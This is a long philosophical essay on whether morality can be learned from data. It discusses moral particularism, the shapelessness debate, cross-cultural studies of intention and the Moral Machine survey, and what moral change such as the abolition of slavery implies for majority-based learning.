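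Some of these changes reverse earlier ones. In an example from Simon Kirchin, which Väyrynen quotes, refusing to share chocolate with a young child who longs for it might be cruel. If her teeth are at risk, refusing can be kind. If someone has also just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder to share the chocolate after all. Kirchin thinks such variations can continue indefinitely, and Anscombe thought much the same about the circumstances that cancel a debt.

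Holism rules out one simple way of learning morality from data. Suppose a program scores remarks for kindness by adding up fixed weights for their features. Teasing would have to raise the score between friends and lower it between strangers, and no single weight can do both. A programmer can fix this by letting features interact. If teasing counts for −2 and teasing a friend adds another 5, teasing scores 3 between friends and −2 between strangers. The program still follows a rule, even though teasing raises the score in one case and lowers it in the other.

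Defenders of moral principles make the same reply. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that Kant can be read as a holist, since on his theory making someone happy counts in favour of an act only when the happiness and the means to it are morally acceptable. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any exceptionless principles would be "cosmic accidents". That depends on what morality is. If goodness were simply pleasure without malice, for example, it would be no accident that pleasure counts only when free of malice.

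McKeever and Ridge also argue that moral skill depends on there being a pattern. A wise person can judge reliably in all sorts of new circumstances, which they think is possible only if a limited number of considerations can be reasons and a limited number of conditions can affect them, in regular ways. The argument has some force, but real people are less reliable than this wise person. Someone who usually judges well in familiar surroundings may know many local regularities even if no complete set exists.

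A more cautious particularist can accept that there are moral principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* suggests that the strongest defensible form of particularism is only the view that moral thought doesn't depend on principles to be rational, and that a perfect judge would need far more than a grasp of principles and the ability to apply them. A defender of data-driven ethics could welcome this view, because a program that learns from cases doesn't need to be given principles either.

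### Going on from finitely many cases

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) begin *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* by noting that descriptive information changes people's moral judgements. We may think someone acted wrongly in breaking a promise, change our verdict when we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and change it back when we learn that many more people died as a result. They object to shapelessness, the view that the cases a moral word covers share no descriptive pattern, because people learn moral words from a limited number of cases and then apply them correctly to new ones. They conclude that, since nobody can learn every application one by one, the cases must share a pattern that learners have picked up, even if nobody can say what it is.

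A simple calculation shows why the view that moral concepts follow a learnable pattern is attractive. Suppose an observer describes remarks by ten yes-or-no features, which gives 1,024 possible combinations, and has learned whether a remark is cruel for 1,000 of them. There are 16,777,216 ways to classify the other 24, and all of them fit what she has learned. If cruelty followed no pattern, she could only guess. People do much better than that, so their use of the word must follow some pattern, and they must be disposed to expect patterns of that kind.

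It is harder to show that the regularity is a feature all cruel acts share. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games have no such feature. Chess may resemble poker in one way and poker may resemble football in another, without all three sharing a property. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that games then share the disjunctive property of having one or another of the features that link them. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, replies that some disjunctions are too trivial to matter. All acts of stealing and killing have the property of being either stealing or killing, and no particularist has ever denied it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith need a disjunction that a learner could use to classify acts it does not already list.

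Tsu also asks how anyone could learn the pattern. People with limited minds could hardly acquire it if it is enormously complicated, and somebody should have stated it by now if it is simple. This objection seems weaker to me than it may look to a particularist, since people can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks.

His better objections come from psychology and logic. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people recognise robins as birds faster than they recognise penguins as birds, which suggests that they learn the features of typical birds rather than a feature that every bird has. The philosopher John Horty explains competence with concepts by defaults, which are generalisations that allow exceptions. For example, someone told that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, but withdraws the inference when told that Tweety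 is a penguin. On either theory, people can apply a concept to new cases without having found a feature that all the cases share.

These theories weaken the case for a shared feature, but they make data-driven ethics more plausible, because a program can store typical cases, compare new ones with them and learn exceptions. It will make most of its mistakes with unusual cases. Forgetting to invite someone to a party, for example, is an unusual case of cruelty, and people argue about acts like that far more than about kicking dogs.

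Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that words apply to things because of how those things are. For example, we expect someone who defends abortion but opposes infanticide to point to a difference between them. They argue that if right acts had nothing in common at the natural level, it would be incredible that people applied the same word to them so consistently. Tsu offers jade as a counterexample. Jewellers consistently use the word for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry. He adds that whether two things are alike depends on what one compares. The two minerals may look alike in a photograph but differ in laboratory tests.

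People may also apply a word consistently because they have learned to see things in the same way. In Tsu's example, an elderly man puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer recognises this as filial piety, but a foreigner might watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common and still not know why anyone calls them pious. McDowell says that competent speakers share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, which includes their interests, sense of humour and sense of what is outrageous.

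On this explanation, cruel acts may still have something non-evaluative in common. They do if they are the acts that provoke a certain response in people with a certain upbringing, and a psychologist can describe both the response and the upbringing without evaluative words. Väyrynen notes that a theory of this kind supports shapelessness only if such a description is impossible. A learner would still have to study the people who respond as well as the acts.

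### Other words that resist definition

Väyrynen doubts that the difficulty of defining moral words has much to do with morality. He grants, for the sake of argument, that nobody can say what cruel acts have in common without using the word *cruel*. But philosophers have also struggled to define *horse* and *red* in other terms, and it is hard to say what painful experiences share except that they are painful. Biologists who classify the structures of living things face a similar problem. An embryo may develop a structure normally even without a gene that usually helps to build it, because other genes do the same job, so the underlying molecules may not show what the structures have in common. If so many words resist definition in other terms, that resistance can't show that evaluation is special.

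The comparison with horses is encouraging for data-driven ethics, because children learn to recognise horses as they learn what a sale is, from examples and without a definition. McDowell could accept the comparison and use it against data-driven ethics. He thinks that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations acquired in training, which nobody could reconstruct from outside the practice. On that view, moral words pose no special problem, but only because every learner needs some initiation into a practice.

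Väyrynen then points out that ordinary context-dependence makes many classes look more disorderly than they are. An old bumblebee is far younger than an old redwood, so the things people call old share no common age. Among bumblebees, though, a single age threshold may be enough to pick out the old ones. He thinks many evaluative words work this way. Suppose that selfishness means putting one's own happiness ahead of a sufficiently greater gain for others, where "sufficiently greater" means at least twice one's own gain within a family and at least ten times among strangers. A man who keeps something worth 1 to him that would have been worth 5 to someone else is selfish if that person is his sister, but not if that person is a stranger. A learner who ignored the relationship would find the same choice labelled both selfish and not selfish, but one who recorded it could learn both thresholds.

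Words that combine several qualities can also follow a pattern that can be learned. A committee that wants to hire a good philosopher may decide to give clarity and originality more weight than rigour. An observer who knows this has a decent chance of predicting how the committee will rank the next candidate, although another department would rank that candidate differently.

The explanation is plausible where the context fixes a standard. The context may not fix one between business partners who are also cousins, and people who argue about whether one of them was selfish may be arguing about what the standard should be. More data about families and strangers won't settle that argument. Roberts also notes that those who believe in irreducibly thick concepts may treat even *suffering* as evaluative. If *happiness* is evaluative too, because we have to decide whether a drugged stupor counts,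 then the thresholds for selfishness depend on another evaluation.

### Finding the pattern without labels

A pattern in people's moral verdicts does not guarantee that morality can be learned from data, though defenders of data-driven ethics often argue that it does. A learner may be unable to discover the pattern without help from people who already judge well. For example, a program given only chemical analyses of stones would put jadeite and nephrite in separate groups, with no basis for joining them. If jewellers labelled fifty specimens of each as jade, the program could easily learn that jade is one or the other. The chemical data would be the same in both cases, but the labels would add information about which differences to ignore.

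Unlabelled film of cruelty raises the same difficulty as unlabelled film of sales. A program that sorted scenes by whether somebody winced would group the spinal tap with the kicking of the dog and miss the person who never learned about the party. It might do better if it used the reactions of bystanders, who rebuke the man who kicks the dog and thank the doctor, but those reactions, like the grocer's ledger, already contain people's judgements.

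A program that predicted new uses of *cruel* as well as people do would seem to refute McDowell's claim about outsiders. His supporters could answer that the program had grasped the point of the concept and so was no longer an outsider. Unless they say beforehand what grasping the point involves besides making correct predictions, no successful prediction could count against the claim. Systems trained on human writing are a poor test because their training data includes many examples of people calling things cruel.

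The labels also have to be right. Väyrynen points out that people can fully understand a word and still be mistaken about what it applies to. If office staff joke every day about a trainee's accent and call it banter, a program trained on their descriptions will find a real pattern in how they use the word, but the jokes may still be cruel.

If the staff learned that the trainee cried on the way home, several of them might change their minds. Others might already know and think she ought to toughen up. This second group and its critics would disagree only about how much her distress matters, and anyone choosing between their labels would have to take a side on that.

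## Moral differences between cultures

A researcher who compares whole societies often has only a table of answers that people gave, in many languages, to questions somebody else wrote, and cannot ask the respondents what they meant. Such tables, along with anthropologists' reports, are the main evidence for descriptive relativism, the view that societies differ in their basic moral judgements. If they do, a program that learns morality from records will learn a different morality in each place. But, as Duncker argued, opposite answers amount to a moral difference only if the people who gave them were judging the same thing.

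### Intentions in ten societies

People in Europe and North America generally think it worse to injure someone on purpose than by accident, and many psychologists assumed that people everywhere agree. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested this assumption on 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small communities of hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

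Each participant heard four short stories about acts such as hitting someone, poisoning a village well, taking another person's bag or eating a forbidden food. In one version of the theft, a man took the bag deliberately, and in another he mistook it for his own. Two other versions did not say whether he meant to take it, but gave him a motive for or against doing so, such as seeing that the bag held expensive things or nothing of value. Participants then rated how bad the act was, how much the man deserved punishment or reward, and what other people would think of him.

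Barrett and colleagues grouped the deliberate and motivated versions as "high intent" and the rest as "low intent". Across all ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about five. With that increase, if half the participants would call an accidental act bad or very bad, about 83 per cent would say the same of a deliberate one. For theft the odds rose twentyfold, which would raise the share from half to 95 per cent. For the forbidden food they rose by a factor of only 1.5, which would raise it from half to 60 per cent, and that increase may have been due to chance.

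Societies varied widely around these averages. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and it had no significant overall effect on Yasawa or among the Himba. Participants judged the poisoning the most harmful of the four acts, yet the man's intent made little or no difference to how the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans judged him.

In another set of stories, a man struck somebody but had a possible excuse. Nearly everywhere, people largely excused him if he was defending himself or had to reach a bucket to put out a fire. If he was insane, or thought he was breaking up a real fight when the men were only playing, people in Los Angeles blamed him much less but people on Yasawa did not. His sincere belief that it was praiseworthy to hit weak people to toughen them up did not reduce the blame in any society.

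Barrett and colleagues concluded that people in every society sometimes take an agent's reasons into account, but that they don't do so everywhere for most kinds of wrongdoing. On average, only about eight people in each society judged each version of each story about intentions, so the lack of a significant effect among the Himba doesn't show that they ignore intentions. The differences between societies are better supported, because the statistical model that best fitted the answers allowed the effect of intent to vary between societies.

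### Differences between contexts

Five years later, Barrett and the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe reconsidered the results in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021). They argue that people everywhere consider intentions in some contexts and disregard them in others, depending on who acted, what that person did and why anyone is judging them. They deny that some cultures simply care less about what goes on in people's minds. An apparent general difference between two cultures may be a difference in how they treat one kind of act.

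Many people in Madagascar believe that incest causes failed crops, miscarriages and the deaths of children, whether or not the couple knew they were related. Yet the same adults expect someone who accidentally kills a neighbour's chicken to apologise and replace it, while someone who kills it on purpose has to face a village assembly and pay punitive damages. A researcher who asked only about incest would conclude that the Malagasy ignore intentions. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, argue that people understand the role of intention even in cases of incest, but are also thinking about a more troubling question, which concerns society as a whole and not the couple's guilt.

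Barrett and Saxe suggest a similar explanation for the poisoned well. In the story, a man puts insecticide into the water, and in one version he believes it is safe. People who depend on scarce water may think that putting anything into a shared supply is dangerous. They could agree with people in Los Angeles that a reasonable mistake is an excuse, and disagree only about whether this mistake was reasonable. In Duncker's terms, the act would have a different situational meaning for them. The explanation is plausible, but to test it somebody would have to ask the Himba how careful a person ought to be near a well.

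Americans also disregard intentions in some contexts. Under strict liability, a person is legally responsible for harm even if he neither wanted nor foresaw it, and American courts have always applied this rule to the owners of wild animals. Americans with no legal training apply a similar standard to speeding, though not to reckless driving. American students hold a lorry driver who hits a cyclist more liable if he was driving for a business.

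The purpose of judging matters too. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, village courts try to restore peace between neighbours. The offender's family and community usually help him pay compensation, and the court does not ask what he intended. Serious and repeat offenders go before the state's courts, which require evidence of intent. Someone who saw only the village courts' payment records might think that the Enga have no interest in motives. Americans make a similar distinction when they award compensatory damages to the victim of an accident and keep punitive damages for conduct that outrages them. Purpose can't fully explain the results from the ten societies, though, because participants' ratings of badness, punishment and reputation rose and fell together. People who wanted compensation but didn't blame the man would have called for a payment while rating the act as less bad.

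Researchers lose much of this detail when they turn ethnographies into data. Curtin and colleagues searched an archive of ethnographies from 146 societies for rules of strict liability. They found enough information on 38 societies and classified 16 of them as having such rules, usually for homicide. One was the Gikuyu of Kenya. Barrett and Saxe point out that Gikuyu morality also covers honesty, generosity, courage and other personal qualities, so a label based on how a people deals with killings is a poor guide to how its members generally judge one another.

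What people say about their own judgements can mislead as well. The Ku Waru, who also live in Papua New Guinea, say that nobody can know another person's mind, and in legal disputes they hardly ever claim to know what someone was thinking. But the anthropologist Alan Rumsey found that Ku Waru parents and children talk about lying and deceit much more often than North American families do, which suggests that they are interested in other people's thoughts. He thinks that when the Ku Waru call minds unknowable, they are warning each other not to trust what people say about their own motives.

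Barrett and Saxe also reinterpret the figures from the ten societies. The effect of intent varied about as much between the four offences as between the societies, which supports their claim that the kind of act matters. They give more weight to another result, that societies differed about twice as much in how severely they judged particular offences. This seems to me weaker evidence, because one society may judge theft more harshly than another without caring more or less about the thief's intent. Their view implies that the effect of intent should depend on the combination of offence and society. The original analysis found such an effect, but Barrett and colleagues called it modest. The figures are therefore compatible with the contextual view but don't establish it.

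Some contexts affect moral judgement in the same way in very different societies. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people condemned a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority had approved it. People may therefore answer a survey question differently if it leaves out the time and place and they imagine different settings.

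### Millions of choices about a car

The Moral Machine, whose answers Noothigattu and colleagues turned into a voting system for cars, was meant to avoid such gaps by showing everyone the same pictures. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies or territories. In each dilemma the user clicked on one of two outcomes, each of which killed a different group of up to five characters. A session had 13 dilemmas, most of which a program drew from about 26 million possibilities.

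The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six concerned the characters: whether they were people or pets, how many there were, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The others were whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the characters were inside the car or in front of it, and whether saving them required the car to swerve.

Awad and colleagues measured each preference by its average marginal component effect. For age, this is the probability that users spared the younger characters minus the probability that they spared the older ones, averaged over everything else that varied. The result was 0.49, so users spared the younger characters in about three out of four dilemmas (0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49). The strongest preferences were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users showed a moderate preference for pedestrians who crossed legally,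 and weaker ones for women, fit people and people of high status.

To compare countries, the researchers took the 130 with at least 100 respondents, gave each a score on all nine preferences and grouped countries with similar scores. They found three clusters:

| Cluster | Countries it includes | How its preferences differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and many European countries | The other two clusters differed from it mainly in the ways listed below |
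| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, among others | Weaker preferences for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preferences for the young, women, fit people and people of high status; a weaker one for people over pets |

Most of these differences are in how strong a preference is. In nearly all countries, for example, users preferred to save women, but the preference was stronger in some than in others. The clusters match an existing map of world cultures fairly well, which suggests the differences aren't just noise. But the users selected themselves by visiting a website about driverless cars, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what a society wants.

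People can interpret the same picture differently. Users from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues think this is probably because they are used to seeing people break rules without punishment. A pedestrian who crosses on red may seem no more careless than anyone else in a city where most people do it, but may seem to have accepted the risk in a city where almost everybody waits. If so, users from the two cities may agree about how a car should treat careless people, and the preference recorded under "sparing the lawful" combines their moral views with what they know about crossing the road.

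Awad and colleagues did not claim that popular preferences settle what cars should do. In 2017 a German ethics commission ruled that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the users' strong preference for sparing the young. The researchers say a government may reject this preference but should be ready to explain why and to face public anger when a car kills a child.

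For a follow-up study, the same website offered three older dilemmas with no driverless cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. In the first dilemma, Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In Loop, diverting the trolley saves the five only because the body of the one worker stops it. In Footbridge, someone has to push a large man in front of the trolley to save the five. On average across countries, 81 per cent of people accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, although the percentages varied considerably.

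This is some of the best evidence for a moral pattern shared across cultures, though an estimated third of the participants were young, college-educated men. Its significance depends on why people answered as they did. Acceptance of the sacrifice was higher in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily replace old friends with new ones (the correlation was 0.67 for Switch). Earlier research had found that people have less trust in someone who endorses such sacrifices. People in societies where new friends are hard to find may therefore have more reason to reject the sacrifice. Awad and colleagues allow that this pressure might change people's views or stop them from admitting those views, and a click on a website doesn't show which.

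### When equal treatment is an option

Users of the Moral Machine could not say that a self-driving car should treat everybody alike. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected that this made users seem to favour inequality. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), they asked 1,129 people in the United States and Britain to choose which of two groups a car should save, and found much the same preferences as among the website's users. They gave another 1,223 people a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally. In the choice between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women when they had to pick one group, but 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment when it was offered. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

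Like Kim and colleagues, Bigman and Gray note that dilemmas about race might have revealed a bias that people would not want in a car. Sołoducha reads Bigman and Gray as arguing that designers should follow an egalitarian principle instead of the empirical results. But Bigman and Gray's evidence for equality is also a survey, so the dispute is over which survey better represents what people want.

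The creators of the Moral Machine objected to the wording in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. The first two options described killing one group to save another, but the third didn't include the word *kill*. They argued that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described the same policy and attracted fewer people. Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex, fitness and status. But support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, and 53.1 per cent now preferred to save pedestrians who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

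The creators also argued that users who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing whom to save, and that if millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the results. It would have disappeared only if nearly all users had ignored age. Suppose half the users always saved the younger group and the other half ignored age, saving the younger group half the time. Together they would save the younger group in three dilemmas out of four, and the measured effect would be 0.50, almost exactly what Awad and colleagues found. A strong average preference for the young is therefore compatible with half the users wanting cars to ignore age.

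The same arithmetic raises a difficulty for Bigman and Gray. About 80 per cent of their respondents said cars should treat children and old people equally. If 80 per cent of the website's users had ignored age, the effect could not have been greater than 0.20. Although the two groups were different, the size of the gap suggests that many people who endorse equal treatment would still save the child if they had to choose.

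The website had also let users state their preferences by moving sliders, whose midpoint meant equal treatment, and 585,531 people moved at least one. For sex and fitness, the most common setting was equal treatment, but for age it wasn't. Users had favoured people of high social status in the dilemmas, but they set the status slider to equal treatment. The sliders were not neutral, because each started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices. Anyone who wants to program a car with the public's preference about status has to decide whether the choices or the sliders represent it. The website's creators thought that users would probably be unhappy if anyone acted on the bias in their choices. This is a reasonable judgement about which preferences deserve respect, but it could not have been derived from either set of answers.

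### From disagreement to relativism

Some people infer metaethical relativism from moral differences between societies. The inference needs several steps:

1. Societies give opposite verdicts on some practices.
2. Some of these verdicts would remain opposed even if both societies agreed on the facts and on what the practice was.
3. Where such a disagreement remains, no standard independent of both societies makes either of them right.
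4. Moral judgements are therefore true or false only relative to a society.

The third premise is a philosophical claim that a moral realist will reject, since people can keep disagreeing even if one side is right. The second premise is supposed to come from research, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The Himba's verdict on the poisoned well may reflect a belief about how careful people should be with water, and users who forgive jaywalkers may be used to different streets, so neither case shows a difference in basic values.

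The American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that moral differences between cultures are very hard to establish. To find out whether two peoples are judging the same act, an observer has to interpret their beliefs, circumstances and reasons, which she can do only if she already shares a good deal with them. If a people's moral remarks made no sense to her, she would have better grounds for doubting her translation than for concluding that she had found a new morality.

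Moody-Adams also questioned whether a culture has a single moral outlook that an observer could compare with another culture's. Members of a society argue about its customs, and an anthropologist learns about those customs from particular people. An elder who tells her "We have always done this" may be stating his side of a quarrel with his daughters. National averages can also hide disagreement within a country. If 60 per cent of people in one country and 40 per cent in another approve of a practice, the two countries have opposite majorities, but most of the disagreement is between people in the same country.

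Psychologists who compare moral reasoning across cultures have had trouble interpreting their results. Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral reasoning in stages, with abstract principles at the top. People from collectivist societies appealed to conventions more often, and so got lower scores. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* gives two possible explanations. One, which Kohlberg accepted, is that these people's way of life holds back their moral development. The other is that his scale treats a Western style of argument as the goal of all moral thought. More scores on the same scale would not show which explanation is right.

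Moody-Adams's standard is demanding, and a relativist might object that nobody applies it to neighbours who disagree about abortion. But if people who reach opposite verdicts may still share values, then claims of moral agreement are also in doubt, because two people might spare the same child for reasons that reflect different values. The difficulty of interpretation therefore gives universalists no advantage over relativists. Evidence for either view has to include what people believe about the act as well as their verdict on it.

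### Brandt's fieldwork among the Hopi

The American philosopher Richard Brandt tried to collect evidence of this kind by interviewing members of the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona. He published the results in *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Hopi children sometimes caught a bird, tied a string to it and kept it as a pet. They played with it so roughly that it seldom lived long. One man told Brandt that nobody objected to this, whereas Brandt thought that most white Americans would object.

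Brandt then looked for a difference in belief that could explain the difference in attitude. If the Hopi had thought that birds feel no pain, or that animals that suffer are rewarded after death, they might have shared the Americans' values and disagreed only about the facts. He found no such belief. As far as he could tell, the Hopi saw animals as closer to humans than most white Americans did. He concluded that the two groups had a basic difference of attitude towards causing animals pain.

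The Hopi case is more likely than most to be a disagreement about values, because Brandt checked the obvious alternative explanations. He could not check all of them, and a belief he never asked about might still explain the difference. It is also unclear why nobody objected. Hopi adults may have thought the bird's pain unimportant, or they may have thought it wrong to hurt the bird but not their place to correct somebody else's child. One way to find out would be to ask what they would think of a grown man who did the same. The comparison with white Americans also needs care, since many of them hunted for sport.

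Suppose further interviews removed these doubts, and Hopi adults said they knew the bird was suffering and saw no reason to stop the child. Descriptive relativism would then be true of at least one moral question. A metaethical relativist would say that the Hopi were right by their own standards and Brandt's neighbours by theirs. A realist would say that the bird's pain was a reason to stop the child and that the adults had failed to appreciate it. Both could accept the interviews as accurate.

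## Moral change over time

Researchers cannot question people who accepted slavery in 1700, as Brandt could question the Hopi, although those people's moral views differ from ours as much as those of any living society. Moral change gives critics of data-driven ethics three arguments. The first is that people may need history to understand moral words, and the second is that they may need it to judge whether a consensus deserves trust. The third is that the views of reformers whom later generations admire may look like errors in the records of their own time.

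### Words that have outlived their reasons

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that moral words such as *ought* had lost the context needed to understand them. He compared this to an imagined catastrophe that destroys science. Later generations find some half-burnt books and talk about atoms and mass again, but without the theories and experiments that gave the words their sense. The contexts they would need "have been lost, perhaps irretrievably", he wrote in a passage that Leadership University's *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre* quotes.

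MacIntyre's example was the Polynesian word *taboo*. Captain Cook's sailors learned in the 1770s that Polynesian men and women were not supposed to eat together. When they asked why, people told them it was taboo, but could say little about what that meant. MacIntyre suspected that the prohibitions had once rested on beliefs that made sense of them, and that the islanders had lost the beliefs but kept the prohibitions. King Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii in 1819, and MacIntyre took how easily he did it as a sign that they no longer had any support. He imagined modern philosophers analysing the word. One might decide that *taboo* names a property no science can detect, and another that it expresses disapproval. Either analysis could account for how the islanders used the word and still miss that it was a relic.

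In *MacIntyre and the Emotivists*, Mahon quotes an earlier essay by MacIntyre on how *ought* might also have become a relic. People first told each other to do something because it would make them happy, then because God commanded it as the way to happiness, then only because God commanded it, and finally they just said "Do this." While people agreed about what a human life was for, facts could support a moral conclusion, much as a watch's poor timekeeping shows that it is a bad watch. On this account, the gap between *is* and *ought* is partly a result of history.

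A program trained on records of Hawaiian life in 1810 might have predicted perfectly which meals would cause outrage without showing whether there was still any reason for the outrage. Data from other societies might not have helped either. Boss, in *Historicism without Relativism*, quotes MacIntyre's view that "morality which is no particular society's morality is to be found nowhere". If MacIntyre is right, a program that averages the writings of many societies will not reproduce the morality of any of them.

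The comparison with taboo suits some moral words better than others. A parent who tells a child not to kick the dog can explain that it hurts the dog. MacIntyre's case is stronger where one person appeals to rights and another to the general welfare, and neither can say why the other should give way. A word can also acquire a new use after losing its old one. The Greek word behind *atom* meant something that nobody can cut, but physicists can coherently use *atom* for something they split. Earlier beliefs often survive in writing, so the argument may show only that a learner needs older records and has to connect them with later ones.

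The end of the Hawaiian taboos was also less peaceful than MacIntyre's account suggests. A cousin of the king rebelled to defend the old religion and died in battle that December. The taboos had kept women from eating pork, bananas and some other foods, and powerful women at court, including the king's mother, had urged him to end the taboos. Some people had more reason than others to want the rule gone, even if nobody could explain it to Cook's sailors.

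### Whose opinions made the consensus

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2014), in *Interview by Simon Cushing*, says that three hundred years ago only isolated people condemned slavery. Today hardly anybody defends it. Most people think humanity learned something in between, and Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how we could know this without assuming that our present beliefs are correct. She proposes examining how people came to hold the old view and the new one.

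In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson says that people with the power to impose rules on others tend to believe that everybody finds those rules acceptable. American slaveholders published many books claiming that their slaves were contented and better off than northern workers, whom employers dismissed whenever trade was bad. A library of these books would contain many claims about how slaves felt but very little testimony from slaves. Anderson points instead to what people did. Slaves kept escaping to the north, and no stream of free workers went south to ask to be enslaved. Slaves who stayed broke tools, left the plantation without a pass, and killed and roasted their owners' pigs. She interprets these acts as a refusal to accept the system.

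Opponents of slavery could share the bias. The French philosopher Condorcet thought that slavery violated people's rights, but he proposed to end it so gradually that most of those born into it would remain slaves for decades. He feared economic collapse and the ruin of the slaveholders. Yet he wanted women's rights recognised at once. Anderson concludes that he gave less weight to the continued subjection of black slaves than to that of white women. Jorati (2025) explains in *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* that other writers of the period opposed immediate abolition because they thought slavery had left many enslaved people unable to live well in freedom.

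Anderson thinks it took more than argument to change people's minds about slavery. British campaigners petitioned parliament and boycotted sugar grown by slaves, while enslaved people across the Atlantic resisted. Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. After emancipation, former slaves in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States disputed the terms of their work. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that they won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them on moral principle alone. She calls such challenges to existing rules *contention*, and thinks they help correct the bias of the powerful by making it hard to ignore the people who live under those rules.

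A belief can have a disreputable origin and be true, so none of this settles whether slavery is wrong. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. But the origin of a belief can still be evidence of how reliable it is, as Smyth (2020) argues in *A genealogy of emancipatory values*. If a man learns that he heard a restaurant was dirty from the owner of the one next door, he has less reason to believe it, though he doesn't know that the restaurant is clean. In the same way, the planters' profits don't refute their claim that slaves were contented, but they make the agreement of a thousand planters much weaker evidence than the agreement of a thousand independent witnesses. Anderson makes a similarly limited claim for her own method, which she compares to blinding in a drug trial. Blinding makes the result more trustworthy but can't guarantee that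 it is true.

Her account leaves two difficulties. The first is that social movements can also spread bad ideas. She accepts this, and suggests asking whether a movement challenges the biases of powerful people. But a mob may sincerely believe that the minority it attacks is powerful, so somebody still has to find out who has power over whom. The second is that infants, animals and people not yet born can't take part in contention. A hen that leaves its cage whenever the door is open gives some evidence of what it wants, but it can't campaign for it. In such cases people have to rely more on the kind of reflection that failed Condorcet.

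### The reformer as an outlier

Suppose a researcher in a slave-holding society asks 10,000 free adults whether it is permissible to own slaves, and 9,700 say yes. A method that follows the majority will return "permissible". For a random sample of that size, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about a third of a percentage point, so the researcher can be very confident that most free adults approve. With a million answers and the same approval rate, the margin would shrink to about a thirtieth of a point. A program that always answered "permissible" would agree with about 97 in every 100 new respondents.

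The remaining 300 might even be removed during data preparation. If the researcher identifies careless respondents by how often they disagree with everyone else, she may discard the abolitionists along with people who ticked boxes at random. The Acton Institute describes support for abolishing the slave trade as an "eccentric and extreme view" until the 1780s.

She could improve the survey by asking the slaves. But if there are 4,000 and they all object, 9,700 of the 14,000 people surveyed, or 69 per cent, still approve. In eighteenth-century Jamaica, where slaves greatly outnumbered free people, asking them would have reversed the result. It is hard to believe that slavery was wrong in Jamaica but permissible wherever slaves were in the minority.

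Trusting the outliers instead would be no better. The same society may contain a few people who think that an owner should be free to kill his slaves. They are as far from the average as the abolitionists are, so a researcher would have to consider each group's reasons, and not only how rare its opinion is, to tell which one to listen to.

### Extending the trend

A data-driven method could follow the direction in which opinion is moving, but this would not have reliably predicted the rejection of slavery. Someone who saw approval of slavery fall from 97 per cent to 90 and then to 70 might expect it to keep falling, and so reject slavery before most people did. In 1700, however, there was no fall to extend. Even when the British abolition movement began, according to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), nobody could have predicted how fast it would spread. The movement then lost ground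 for some years in the conservative reaction to the French Revolution, when anyone forecasting from recent events would have expected it to fail.

Opinion can also move steadily towards accepting slavery. Most early Protestant colonial projects planned to employ free labourers, as Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* describes, but European workers insisted on tolerable conditions and died in large numbers, and slaves were readily available. If 40 per cent of settlers on a hypothetical island accepted slavery in the first decade, 60 per cent in the second and 80 per cent in the third, a straight line through these figures would reach 100 per cent in the fourth. Any reason to extend the British trend but not this one has to come from outside the figures.

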